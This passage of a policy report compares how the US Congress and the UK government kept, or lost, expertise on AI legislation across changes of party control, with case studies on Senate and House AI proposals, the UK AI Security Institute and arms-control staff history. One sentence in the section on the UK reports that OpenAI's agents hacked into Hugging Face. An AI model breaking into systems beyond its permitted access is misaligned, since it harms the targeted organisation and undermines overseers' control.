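Republicans won the presidency and a 53–47 Senate majority (Walsh and Davis, 2024). They also kept the House, by 220 seats to 215 in the final count (Roll Call, 2024). If a new majority loses what the old one learned, the Senate's work should have fared worse than the House's.

The comparison has limits because a proposal from the House still needs the Senate and the president. The House also changed, since the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee both got new Republican chairmen that January.

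A change of majority also affects the two chambers' staffs very differently. In the House, the minority party usually gets about a third of a committee's staff, however close the election was. Senate leaders normally divide the money roughly according to seats. Two examples show how much this matters, leaving out the few aides who serve both parties:

| Committee | Old majority's aides | After it loses the chamber | Posts lost |
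|---|---|---|---|
| House committee with 88 aides (Energy and Commerce in 2023) | 59 | 29 | 30 |
| Senate committee with 50 aides, seats moving from 51–49 to 47–53 | 25 or 26 | 23 or 24 | 2 |

The Senate's change in party control in 2025 probably moved few staff jobs, but it shifted a great deal of power because Republicans now chaired every committee.

The Commerce Committee is the clearest case. In 2024 its Democratic chair, Maria Cantwell, and Young sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act. It would have given a basis in law to the government's AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, saw the bill as an extension of President Biden's approach. At the markup he proposed replacing it with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI executive order and anything like it. No other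 senator supported him, according to Axios (2024), but he became the committee's chairman months later.

The aides who had helped Cruz oppose the bill presumably moved up with him. If so, the committee still had staff who knew the bill well, but they did not want it revived. Schumer told the Senate that Republicans had walked away from more than a year of talks after the election. He also named Rounds and Young as partners who wanted to continue, so the "handful" of holdouts he blamed seems a better explanation than a change of mind across the whole party.

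### Twelve recommendations, two years later

These are six recommendations from each document, with what had become of them by December 2026.

| Senate roadmap | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI | Congress mostly extended the previous year's budget in 2025 | Dropped |
| Pass the CREATE AI Act, to give researchers shared computing power | Obernolte and Don Beyer refiled it in March 2025. A pilot has run without it since 2024 | Reintroduced |
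| Fund the AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and narrowed its mission | Overtaken |
| Consider a law on intimate images shared without consent | The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025 | Enacted |
| Work out when to require testing before release | Later bills skip the study and impose testing or approval | Overtaken |
| Define AGI and assess its risks | The defence law of December 2025 ordered a Pentagon committee to study advanced AI, including AGI | Enacted in part |

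| House report | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Study existing AI rules across sectors, as groundwork for any decision on overriding state law | The House voted to bar state AI laws five months later | Dropped |
| Give victims of harmful deepfakes the tools they need | The TAKE IT DOWN Act. A bill letting victims sue passed the Senate again in January 2026 | Enacted in part |
| Oversee autonomous weapons policy | The defence law of December 2024 requires yearly reports on such weapons | Enacted |
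| Leave AI mainly to existing regulators | The three main AI proposals of late 2026 would create a new regulator | Overtaken |
| Make the customers who benefit pay for new power infrastructure | Democrats took up the idea for data centres in 2026 | Revived, not law |
| Evaluate chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI | The renamed safety institute took on part of this | Overtaken |

Judging by these examples, the Senate's proposals did no worse than the House's, but twelve easily traced items can't settle the matter, and the two lists overlap. The results column also makes both documents look more influential than they were. In the case of the reports on autonomous weapons, the task force was describing something Congress was about to do anyway. The defence law containing them was already written when the task force published its report, and President Biden signed it six days later.

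The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the best-documented success. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced it a month after the roadmap. It passed the Senate in 2024 but died in the House, and they reintroduced it in January 2025. In this case the change of control helped, because Cruz had become committee chair and the first lady, Melania Trump, was campaigning for the bill.

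Young had told Axios that he was happy to rename his bill if that would satisfy its critics. The Trump administration ended up renaming the institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The testing staff therefore kept their remit even though the bill meant to secure it failed, but that remit still depends on the Commerce Department's support.

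### The fight over state laws

The House task force report explained that Congress could override state laws in several ways, wholly or in part, and warned that the legal questions were complicated. Its only recommendation on the subject was to study the existing rules first.

On 22 May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. Eleven of the task force's 12 Republicans were still in the House, and all 11 voted for the bill, although the study they had asked for had not been done. The bill was mainly about taxes, so their votes are poor evidence of what they thought about AI.

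In the Senate, the bill was moving under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions without a real effect on the budget. Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with him on a shorter version, then changed her mind and joined Cantwell in moving to strike it. The Senate struck it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again through the annual defence bill that winter and failed. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

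Turnover can't explain much of this episode. The task force had disbanded, but nearly all its members and presumably most of their aides were still there, and the report was five months old. The House ignored recent advice from its own members because its leaders wanted something else. More institutional memory wouldn't have changed that, although institutional memory may have helped Cantwell, whose aides had spent the previous two years on AI bills and knew what a ban on state rules would leave uncovered.

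### Staff, members or events

Nobody seems to have published an account of where the aides behind the two documents went, but almost all of their bosses stayed in Congress. All four senators were still in the Senate at the end of 2026, and 22 of the House task force's 24 members returned in January 2025. The other two were both from California. Anna Eshoo, a Democrat, had retired, and Michelle Steel, a Republican, had lost her seat. If the aides stayed at the rates Fong and colleagues found for aides whose bosses stay, between half and two-thirds of them would still work in Congress today, though not necessarily on AI.

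This makes the staff explanation hard to test. When a member stays in Congress, many of their aides stay too, so either could be the reason a bill comes back. Cases where the member left are more useful. Eshoo had sponsored the CREATE AI Act in the House, and her office closed when she left. Obernolte and Beyer, who had been original cosponsors and had helped her lead the House AI caucus, refiled it within three months. A bill with several committed sponsors can survive the loss of one of them and her staff. An aide to Beyer could still have done all the work of bringing the bill back.

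The case for members is stronger because their actions are on the public record. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, sponsored the VET AI Act of 2024, on standards for outside audits of AI systems, which cleared the Commerce Committee but advanced no further. His spokesperson promised in December 2024 to reintroduce it, and he did so the following year, when his party was in the minority. In November 2026, newly re-elected, he told the candidates for Senate leader that they should have a plan from the first day that put support for a "robust third-party evaluation ecosystem" first. In October 2026, two years after her bill on the safety institute failed, Cantwell published a framework that gives the federal government a role in testing AI (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026).

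Proposals can also lapse when their sponsors remain in Congress. All four senators who wrote the roadmap kept their seats, but its $32 billion funding proposal made no progress. The rest of the package also failed, despite Young's and Schumer's enthusiasm.

Outside events explain the timing of Congress's work on AI better than its content. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, Schumer called it a Sputnik moment and urged both parties to resume work (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*), but the roadmap's bills did not advance. In January 2026, after a scandal over sexual images generated by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, the Senate quickly passed the DEFIANCE Act, which lets victims sue. The text was ready because the Senate had passed the same proposal in 2024. The warnings and hacks of September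 2026 had a larger effect, and shifted the debate from whether to study testing before release to who should run it.

On this evidence, which proposals came back depended mostly on which members stayed in Congress, while events explain when those proposals got attention. Staff probably matter most for the quality of the revived proposals, but this is hard to see in the public record because votes and press releases are in members' names.

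### The transition of January 2027

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026 and take over on 3 January. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they flipped seven Republican seats to reach at least 54 in the Senate, and that the Associated Press estimated they would finish with about 255 in the House. By 19 November Hickenlooper was writing that they could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes there. The presidency stays Republican, and McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration.

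The effect on staff should be much larger than in 2025, because this time the House changes hands, as Irwin expected. By the arithmetic above, a committee the size of Energy and Commerce would have to cut about 30 Republican aides. Those aides will also have fewer places to go, since there will be about 40 fewer Republican members' offices. Democrats will need about 30 people at short notice, and an aide who already worked for the minority is the obvious candidate to run a team.

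Some of the departing Republican aides will know why a Republican colleague would or wouldn't accept a given clause. That knowledge matters more with a Republican president, whose signature any AI law needs. It would make sense for the incoming staff director to talk to the outgoing one before January.

The new staff will work on investigations as well as legislation. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the inquiries Democrats have promised, with headings for AI companies, chips, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House. Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, has promised a wide-ranging inquiry into Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Committees may therefore hire investigators before they hire people who can draft a testing requirement. The skills overlap less than one might hope, because a drafter has to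 know what the last three bills got wrong, and investigating a company doesn't teach that.

Several senators want new AI committees. In a letter, Hickenlooper asked for a Select Committee on AI with "power and resources" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, proposed a bipartisan Joint Committee as well as stronger existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Either new committee could hire specialists who work only on AI. But a select committee with separate majority and minority staffs would go through the same upheaval at the next change of party control. The Joint Committee on Taxation avoids this with a single nonpartisan staff that serves both parties and both chambers, and that arrangement would do more to preserve institutional memory than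 what the committee is called.

The leadership contest will affect how much the Senate retains from the 2023 forums. Schumer's office led them, so if he loses, any remaining aides who worked on them will no longer be in the majority leader's office, where they could use that experience. Van Hollen has the advantage of a fresh start and has promised faster action, telling reporters that the Senate "moves like a glacier" (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). He would start with the published roadmap, the guests' written statements, and whatever Heinrich, Rounds and Young can tell him about the rest.

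## The United Kingdom: parliamentary science advice and civil service rotation

When control of the British government changes, ministers and their political advisers leave, but almost every civil servant stays. A large committee in the US House of Representatives, by contrast, has to replace about 30 specialists when control of the House changes.

British ministers introduce most bills that become law. Departmental officials work out the policy and send instructions to government lawyers, who draft the bill, and the governing party's majority usually passes it. Members of the House of Commons (MPs) and of the unelected House of Lords (peers) question ministers, propose amendments and hold inquiries, but write few laws. An MP therefore needs an AI specialist less than a member of Congress does, and most of the AI expertise is in departments.

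By convention, ministers don't normally see the papers of an earlier government of another party, which limits what officials can pass on. An official who worked on a Conservative AI plan in 2023 could advise a Labour minister on the same subject a year later, but couldn't hand over the advice the Conservatives had received.

### Parliament's own experts

Parliament set up the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) in 1989, modelling it on Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. POST has lasted three decades longer than that office, but it is small. *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (2026) puts its permanent staff at 13, while GAO planned for 175 on its science team alone. Those 13 cover subjects from health to housing for both Houses, so very few can follow AI at any time.

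POST makes up for this by consulting outside experts at length for each briefing, according to POST's *What we do*. w4mp's *Are you making the most of POST* (2025) lists POST's AI work since 2023, including a general explainer, a briefing on AI's policy implications, and two briefings on AI in mental healthcare. The mental healthcare briefings cover ethics, regulation and delivery, and would be of little use to someone worried about dangerous models.

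POST also places researchers in Parliament, but for much less time than the American fellowships do. PhD students typically come for three months and work in POST itself, in the libraries or for a select committee. Research and Innovation Portsmouth's *New opportunities for the research community to engage with parliament* (2026) advertised a 13-week fellowship for members of the Royal Society of Chemistry. A fellow has time to write a briefing and not much else, though the briefing stays on POST's website. Because fellows work for Parliament's impartial staff and not for a politician, their funders have less chance of influencing a particular bill.

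Each House has a library that publishes briefings and answers members' questions in confidence, much as CRS does. On 12 October 2026 the Commons Library published *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a general guide to AI risks and their governance. The guide names its author, so an MP's assistant knows whom to call.

Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs or peers that hold inquiries. Clerks and subject specialists employed by the House serve the whole committee, so a new majority has no partisan staff to dismiss. Nobody seems to publish figures on how long these specialists stay.

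### An AI inquiry before and after the 2024 election

The Commons science committee began an inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022, under the Conservative Greg Clark. In its interim report in August 2023, the committee urged ministers to introduce an AI bill that autumn, but they didn't. It published its final report on 28 May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved for a general election. The committee told the next government to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments fell short. It was concerned that the government's new AI Safety Institute had reportedly failed to get access to some companies' models before release.

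Clark did not stand again. Of the 650 MPs elected that July, 335 were new to the Commons. The science committee formed that autumn under Labour's Chi Onwurah also had almost entirely new members, so the politicians had little institutional memory.

The evidence survived, however, because committees usually question witnesses in public and publish the transcripts. The transcripts of a hearing on 15 September 2026 appeared nine days later, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). An MP elected in 2024 could read what AI companies had told Clark's committee. Congressional committees also publish transcripts of their public hearings, but the Senate's closed AI forums left none.

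Some people, mostly peers and officials, also carried knowledge across the election. In November 2024 the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a House of Lords committee that some of its members had "a lot more experience than me" in many of the areas under discussion, according to the Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). One of them was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had co-founded a Cambridge centre on existential risk in 2012. Peers don't face elections, although they rotate off committees. Emran Mian, the department's director general for digital technologies, sat beside Kyle. By February 2026 Mian was running the department as its permanent secretary, according to *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* (Dunton, 2026).

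The concerns of 2024 came up again in 2026. In September Onwurah wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI safety policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the government's lack of legal power to demand access to models.

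That doesn't prove the second committee learned anything from the first, because the institute, whose staff know the access problem at first hand, had given evidence to the second committee in October. The second committee had also only just taken on the subject. The government had abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in July, and in September the science committee's official remit shrank to one small office, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). The MPs who had spent two years on technology policy lost the department they scrutinised, and the AI inquiry went to colleagues who mostly lacked that experience.

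### Why officials keep changing posts

British civil servants apply for each post themselves, and they can seldom get a substantial raise without moving. The Institute for Government, a think tank, has said that pay structures "incentivise such movement", The Independent reported. Whitehall has also long preferred generalists who can run any kind of policy.

The Institute for Government's *Moving on* (2019) found that managers across Whitehall stayed in post for less than two years, and that several departments, including the Cabinet Office, which now runs AI strategy, lost a quarter of their staff annually. *Cabinet Office and MHCLG top staff turnover league table* (Johnstone, 2019) reports that turnover cost up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity, which is less than £200 per civil servant. According to the report, the indirect costs were higher, and changes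 of leadership caused some of the trouble with Universal Credit, the merged welfare benefit.

Later figures are lower, but they leave out moves within a department, such as an official's switch from AI to broadband. In 2023–24, 7.5 percent of officials left the civil service, according to Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls*. Adding transfers between departments brings turnover to just under 13 percent. Transfers were at a record high, probably because of reorganizations such as the creation of DSIT in 2023, so some of the people counted may have kept the same job in a new department.

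If 7.5 percent of managers leave the civil service each year, about seven of ten who worked on AI policy in 2023 would still be officials four years later (10 × 0.925⁴ ≈ 7.3). If the average stay in a post is two years and the chance of moving is constant, only one or two would still be in the same post (10 × e⁻² ≈ 1.4). Congress would keep fewer than five of ten aides over a similar period. Britain therefore keeps more of the people but moves most of them to other posts. Some of those who move will still work on AI, so more than one or two should still cover it.

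### What rotation is good for

Rotation has had several advantages in AI policy. Ollie Ilott was a senior official in the prime minister's private office before becoming director of the AI Safety Institute. The institute was new and needed money, staff and attention from the rest of government, so his background probably helped it more than another machine learning researcher would have. Because civil servants expect to move between posts, the service can also put a team together quickly, as it did for the taskforce that became the institute in 2023.

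The institute depends on a few companies to let it test their models, so officials who spent a whole career dealing with those companies might become reluctant to annoy them. Officials who leave AI work also take some understanding of AI to the health or defence ministry, where they may need it.

These arguments are strongest for posts that mostly involve negotiating inside government. They are weak for someone who designs tests of whether a model can help build a weapon, because that skill takes years to learn and few other departments can use it.

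### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), as it is now called, tries to get around the usual career rules. The government started it in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, according to Longterm Wiki, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November.

The law normally requires "fair and open competition" for civil service jobs, which makes hiring slow. Leading AI researchers are used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates recruitment, can make exceptions for specialist skills needed for a fixed period. It tested "Class Approvals" with AISI, which let the institute hire a small number of people, within agreed limits on the type of role and the interviews, without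 applying to the commission each time. AISI must report regularly on these hires. The commission has since extended the method to other bodies.

Pay is also unusual. An advert reposted by Jobijoba offered £145,000 for a top technical role, made up of a £68,770 salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". The allowance removes the usual reason for changing posts, since a researcher can earn more than most managers without becoming one. AI companies still pay far more. Another government AI team, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, struggled to hire and had 46 of its promised 70 staff in June 2025, according to Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), which cited the Financial Times.

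It is much less clear how long AISI's specialists stay. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing approved for a 24-month temporary appointment, which would end in about spring 2027. Two years is still as long as the average Whitehall manager stays in a post. If all of AISI's hundred or so technical experts were on 24-month terms and none were renewed, it would have to replace about 50 a year. The real number is probably lower, because the commission describes the Class Approvals as covering a small number of people.

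An advert for a deputy director of talent and operations, published under the institute's old name, gave its headcount as about 250, and AISI's 2026 advert for a director gave about 200. The institute may have shrunk, or the two adverts may have counted staff differently, so headcount doesn't settle the question. The careers of the best-known people are easier to follow.

| Person | Earlier role | Position in late 2026 |
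|---|---|---|
| Ollie Ilott | AISI's director until 2025 | Heads the government's new AI Taskforce |
| Jade Leung | AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser | Vice-chair of AISI, with a part-time post at Stanford |
| Henry de Zoete | AI adviser to Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024 | Co-leads AISI |
| Matt Clifford | AI adviser to Keir Starmer, prime minister from 2024 to 2026 | Anthropic, in what Onwurah called a lobbying role |

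Three of the four still work for the government on AI, although Leung gave up both full-time jobs in September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete's return is the most striking, because he advised a Conservative prime minister and now runs an institute for a Labour one. Clifford's move is the British version of an aide becoming a lobbyist, but he also planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Four prominent people can't represent the researchers below them, whom AI companies would be keenest to hire.

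In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. It told staff to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test advanced models, much as its US counterpart did after the US government renamed it four months later. According to *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024. Such a series of measurements is useful institutional memory because new employees can continue it without having met the people who started it.

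No law protects the institute itself. Andy Burnham moved it from DSIT to the Cabinet Office when he became prime minister in July 2026, a change the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced two days later. Huxiu's *上任第二天，英国新首相裁掉了科技部* (2026) reports that responsibility for science has moved between departments five times in about twenty years. It also cites an Institute for Government estimate that a new department costs about £15 million to set up and far more in lost productivity, and says that an earlier merger took two years to work normally. In August, Onwurah was still trying to find out where DSIT's teams would go, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). Ilott's appointment to the taskforce that month, reported in Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), kept at least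 one experienced person in charge.

### The AI bill that never appeared

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise in that July's King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans, but did not include an AI bill. In November Kyle said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and to give the institute more independence.

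Ministers then kept delaying the bill during 2025. Press reports gave several reasons, including a wish to see what the Trump administration would do and a dispute over AI companies' use of copyrighted work. Kyle moved to another department in September 2025. His successor, Liz Kendall, left the government in July 2026, the day before Burnham announced that he was closing DSIT.

Staff turnover doesn't explain the delay very well. Mian was in charge of digital technologies when Kyle made his promise and ran the department while the bill stalled. Ilott worked on AI throughout. The officials who knew most about the bill were still there, and ministers decided other things mattered more.

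Interest revived after the incidents of summer 2026. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that in October the government had added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Members of Congress often do the same, attaching AI proposals to larger bills that are already moving. This method limits what can be added, because Commons amendments must fit the subject of the bill. A cybersecurity bill is an awkward place for rules on liability, for instance.

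Ministers have still not decided how far to regulate AI. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address. That month Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). On 30 November AISI's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" reached the prime minister, who wants an international agreement in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reported that six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to slow the most advanced AI because it might cut off Britain's access to American models.

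### Compared with Congress

Britain's clearest advantage is that it keeps its expertise when the governing party changes. Officials working on AI were not dismissed when the government changed in July 2024, while many Republican committee aides in the House will lose their jobs in January 2027. Britain also has AISI, where specialists can test models for the government at salaries no congressional office could match.

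Parliament has fewer experts of its own than Congress does, so an MP who disagrees with the government about AI has few people to call who know as much as the officials do.

Failed proposals are also harder to revive in Britain than in the United States. Members of Parliament can reintroduce a failed bill, as the Conservative peer Chris Holmes did with one to create an AI regulator, which passed the Lords in May 2024, lapsed when Parliament dissolved and returned in 2025. But such a bill almost never becomes law unless the government supports it, and the government seems never to have published a draft of the AI bill that Labour promised. Most of the officials who worked on the 2024 plan are still in government, but an MP or campaigner who wanted to revive it would have no text to start from, unlike a congressional aide with an old bill.

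## Staff who carried arms control and climate expertise through years of low attention

An old bill is more useful to a congressional office if someone who worked on it can still explain it. AI bills are too recent to show how much that matters over ten or twenty years, but arms control and climate laws are old enough. The best-known aides on those subjects stayed far longer than most staff do. At the rate Fong and colleagues found for aides whose bosses keep winning, only about 7 percent would still work in Congress after seven elections, or 14 years (0.68⁷ ≈ 0.07). The best-known aides are also known because something came of their work. Few people would record an oral history with an aide who spent 15 years on a subject that never came back, so these cases can show ways that staying for years helps but not how often it does.

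### The drafting of Nunn–Lugar

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried and failed to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet Union, which had about 27,000 nuclear weapons, then began to break up. By mid-December the United States had a law that let the Pentagon help store and dismantle those weapons safely. Its sponsors were Senators Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. The programme has been formally named Cooperative Threat Reduction since 1993, but most people call it Nunn–Lugar.

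That autumn, Nunn and Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had first sought a broader package that included humanitarian aid and housing for retired Soviet officers. Colleagues saw it as foreign aid, the White House gave it little support, and they withdrew it in mid-November. Six days later David Hamburg, president of the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, brought several scholars to meet Nunn and Lugar. Ashton Carter of Harvard briefed the senators on *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, his team's study of how control over the arsenal might break down. Carter then stayed behind to draft a new bill with three Senate aides, Robert Bell, Richard Combs and Ken Myers. Two days later he repeated the briefing for 16 senators over breakfast, and on 25 November the Senate adopted the text as an amendment by 86 votes to 8.

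These details come from accounts by participants and historians that Soskis (2013) collected in *Nunn-Lugar Report*. Memoirs need some checking, since Carter and his colleague William Perry later dated the vote to 28 November, which was Thanksgiving Day.

The three aides had very different backgrounds, according to the Wilson Center's *Robert G. Bell*, Combs's memoir *Inside the Soviet Alternate Universe* (2008), and Levine's obituary of Lugar, *Richard Lugar (1932–2019), A Special Kind of Conservative* (2019).

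| Aide | Experience by November 1991 | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Bell (Nunn) | Six years at the Congressional Research Service, then ten on Senate committee staffs | Ran arms control policy at the White House, 1993–99 |
| Richard Combs (Nunn) | 23 years as a diplomat, with three postings to Moscow, then two in the Senate | Left in 1995 for a research centre on nonproliferation |
| Ken Myers Jr. (Lugar) | Probably seven years or more with Lugar | Stayed with Lugar, for nearly 30 years in all |

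Of the aides, Combs knew the most about the Soviet Union but had served in the Senate for the shortest time. He had learned Russian in the army, written a doctorate on Soviet doctrine, and served for eight years at the embassy in Moscow and two at the American mission in Bulgaria. He already had this expertise when Nunn hired him from the State Department. Bell had started as a nonpartisan analyst. The aides' knowledge therefore came more from their long careers on the subject than from long service in Congress.

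Most of what they had ready came from the withdrawn package, and many of its provisions reappeared in the new law. Carter and Perry recalled that the senators and their aides were already "working on a similar scheme" when Carter arrived. A former assistant on the Harvard project said that Nunn was looking for policy tools and found several in the study, and that Carter had not come to pitch a particular programme.

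The scholars contributed evidence and a reason to act quickly. Several senators who had opposed the first package changed their minds within two weeks, a reversal that Nunn and Lugar called the most abrupt they had seen in the Senate. The scholars could supply their analysis at short notice because foundations had funded such work for years. Carnegie began a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, and the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution $5 million in 1989, part of which supported research on joint security measures with the Soviets. Carter recalled in remarks that the Pentagon published that his assistant, Laura Holgate, flew his analysis to Washington the night before the breakfast.

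Soviet officials also came to Washington to ask for help with their weapons. Sara Kutchesfahani, whose dissertation Soskis excerpts, thinks they did more than anyone else to convince the key senators that there was a crisis.

Nunn had his own reasons to act. He had met Gorbachev in Moscow just after the coup, and in an account that Russia Matters published he named the trip as one of three influences on his thinking. Lugar brought Republican support and, Levine writes, persuaded Nunn to accept less money at the start. Soskis was assessing what foundations had achieved, which lends some weight to his conclusion that Nunn might well have passed a similar bill without the Harvard study, though almost certainly not as fast.

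The aides also contributed speed, turning an agreement among senators into legislative text in the last days before Congress went home. I can say little more about their role because they have left little on the record. Newman (2001), in *The United States Congress and the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, interviewed Myers and several other congressional aides and concluded that Congress was decisive in shaping the programme up to 1996. None of the people he interviewed wanted to be quoted by name.

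### Keeping the programme funded

The autumn of 1991 shows how well the aides had prepared, but that was a time of intense attention. The later years are a better test of whether they could sustain an issue that others had forgotten. Levine writes that Lugar had to work for the programme's money every year, especially under President George W. Bush. He inspected sites in the former Soviet Union, came back with photographs, and asked powerful colleagues for favours that he then had to return.

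By this time Nunn's side of the original team had gone. Bell left the Senate in 1993, Combs left in 1995, and Nunn retired soon afterwards. Lugar's staff remained. Andy Semmel handled national security for him for nearly 15 years, and Lugar's chief of staff served for 23, according to The Lugar Center's *Board of Directors*. Myers's son, Kenneth Myers III, joined in 1995 and worked on arms control, treaties and nonproliferation, according to U.S. Strategic Command's *Biography for Kenneth A. Myers III* (2015). He stayed for 14 years and organized the inspection trips. When Barack Obama became president, Lugar's one request was that the younger Myers run the programme. Myers later led the Defense Threat Reduction Agency for more than six years, longer than any other director.

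This is the strongest evidence that long-serving aides keep an issue alive, but Lugar's part is hard to separate from theirs. Aides can plan trips and remember which colleague objected last year, but they can't trade votes and favours as a senator can. Levine thinks the aides stayed so long because Lugar was unusually decent to work for. If he had lost his seat in the 1990s, most of them would probably have left Congress within a couple of years. The Pentagon office that ran the programme also kept much of the practical knowledge, such as which sites it had visited and which contractors did the work.

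The programme needed funding every year, so the aides had regular work to do on it. An aide who holds on to a failed bill has no such annual task.

### The Senate Arms Control Observer Group

In 1985 the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders, Bob Dole and Robert Byrd, set up the Arms Control Observer Group, with President Reagan's support, to spread arms control knowledge beyond a few committees. Its 12 senators, including Nunn and Lugar, could join American delegations at talks with the Soviet Union (Roth 2014, *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*, a history for the Federation of American Scientists).

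Byrd complained that the Foreign Relations Committee became expert on each treaty while most senators learned about it only after the negotiators had finished. The Senate had failed to approve three agreements signed between 1974 and 1979. The new group held regular closed briefings for senators and staff, and some aides could read classified material. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, its organizers slowly built support by taking care to make senators feel that negotiators were listening.

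The Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5 in 1988 and the START treaty on long-range weapons by 93 to 6 in 1992. At least one of the group's first members, Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, voted against both. Roth doubts that anyone can show how much the group contributed, because both parties wanted arms control in those years anyway.

In 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, added missile defence and export controls to the group's work and renamed it the National Security Working Group. Lott presented this as a way to strengthen oversight, but Roth thinks Lott wanted the Senate to pay less attention to arms control. For most of the next decade, with few treaties under negotiation, the group did very little.

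The group met again in 2009 and 2010, while the Obama administration was negotiating New START with Russia. About half of the invited senators attended, and Carl Levin, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the meetings had helped senators raise concerns early. But the group's leading Republican, Jon Kyl, used the meetings to look for weaknesses in the treaty and attack it in front of colleagues. Only four of the thirteen Republicans who voted for the treaty belonged to the group.

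Unlike the AI caucuses, the working group had a staff budget. It was about $700,000 in 2013, when the Senate rejected a proposal to cut it. The budget and briefings outlasted bipartisan support for arms control. A revived group could still teach senators about a treaty but could not make them support one.

Lynn Rusten, who worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee for six years, described the same decline to Mimi Hall of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, shortly before the first Trump administration published its nuclear policy review in 2018. Fewer treaties came before the Senate and the subject mattered less to voters, so the people who replaced departing members and staff had not been forced to learn it. Congress kept its specialized committees throughout, but the result, she said, was "a real loss of institutional knowledge and memory".

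### Richard Perle and the case against arms control

Long-serving staff are just as useful to opponents of arms control. Richard Perle worked from 1969 to 1980 for Senator Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat who favoured large defence budgets. In 1972 President Nixon signed the SALT I agreements, one of which froze the number of missile launchers and left the Soviet Union with more of them than the United States. Jackson disliked that agreement and, according to Perle, voted for it only after the Senate had amended the supporting resolution to call for equality in future agreements (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Perle, 1987*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987).

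The amendment gave Jackson's office a written standard for judging the next treaty. When President Carter signed SALT II in 1979, Perle was still there and knew why the standard existed. He was also well informed about the other side. Before the debate, he co-chaired a lunch group of Senate aides from both camps, which the Federation of American Scientists had suggested to encourage some civility. The Senate never voted on the treaty, because Carter asked for a delay after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, so it is impossible to say whether Jackson and Perle would have defeated it.

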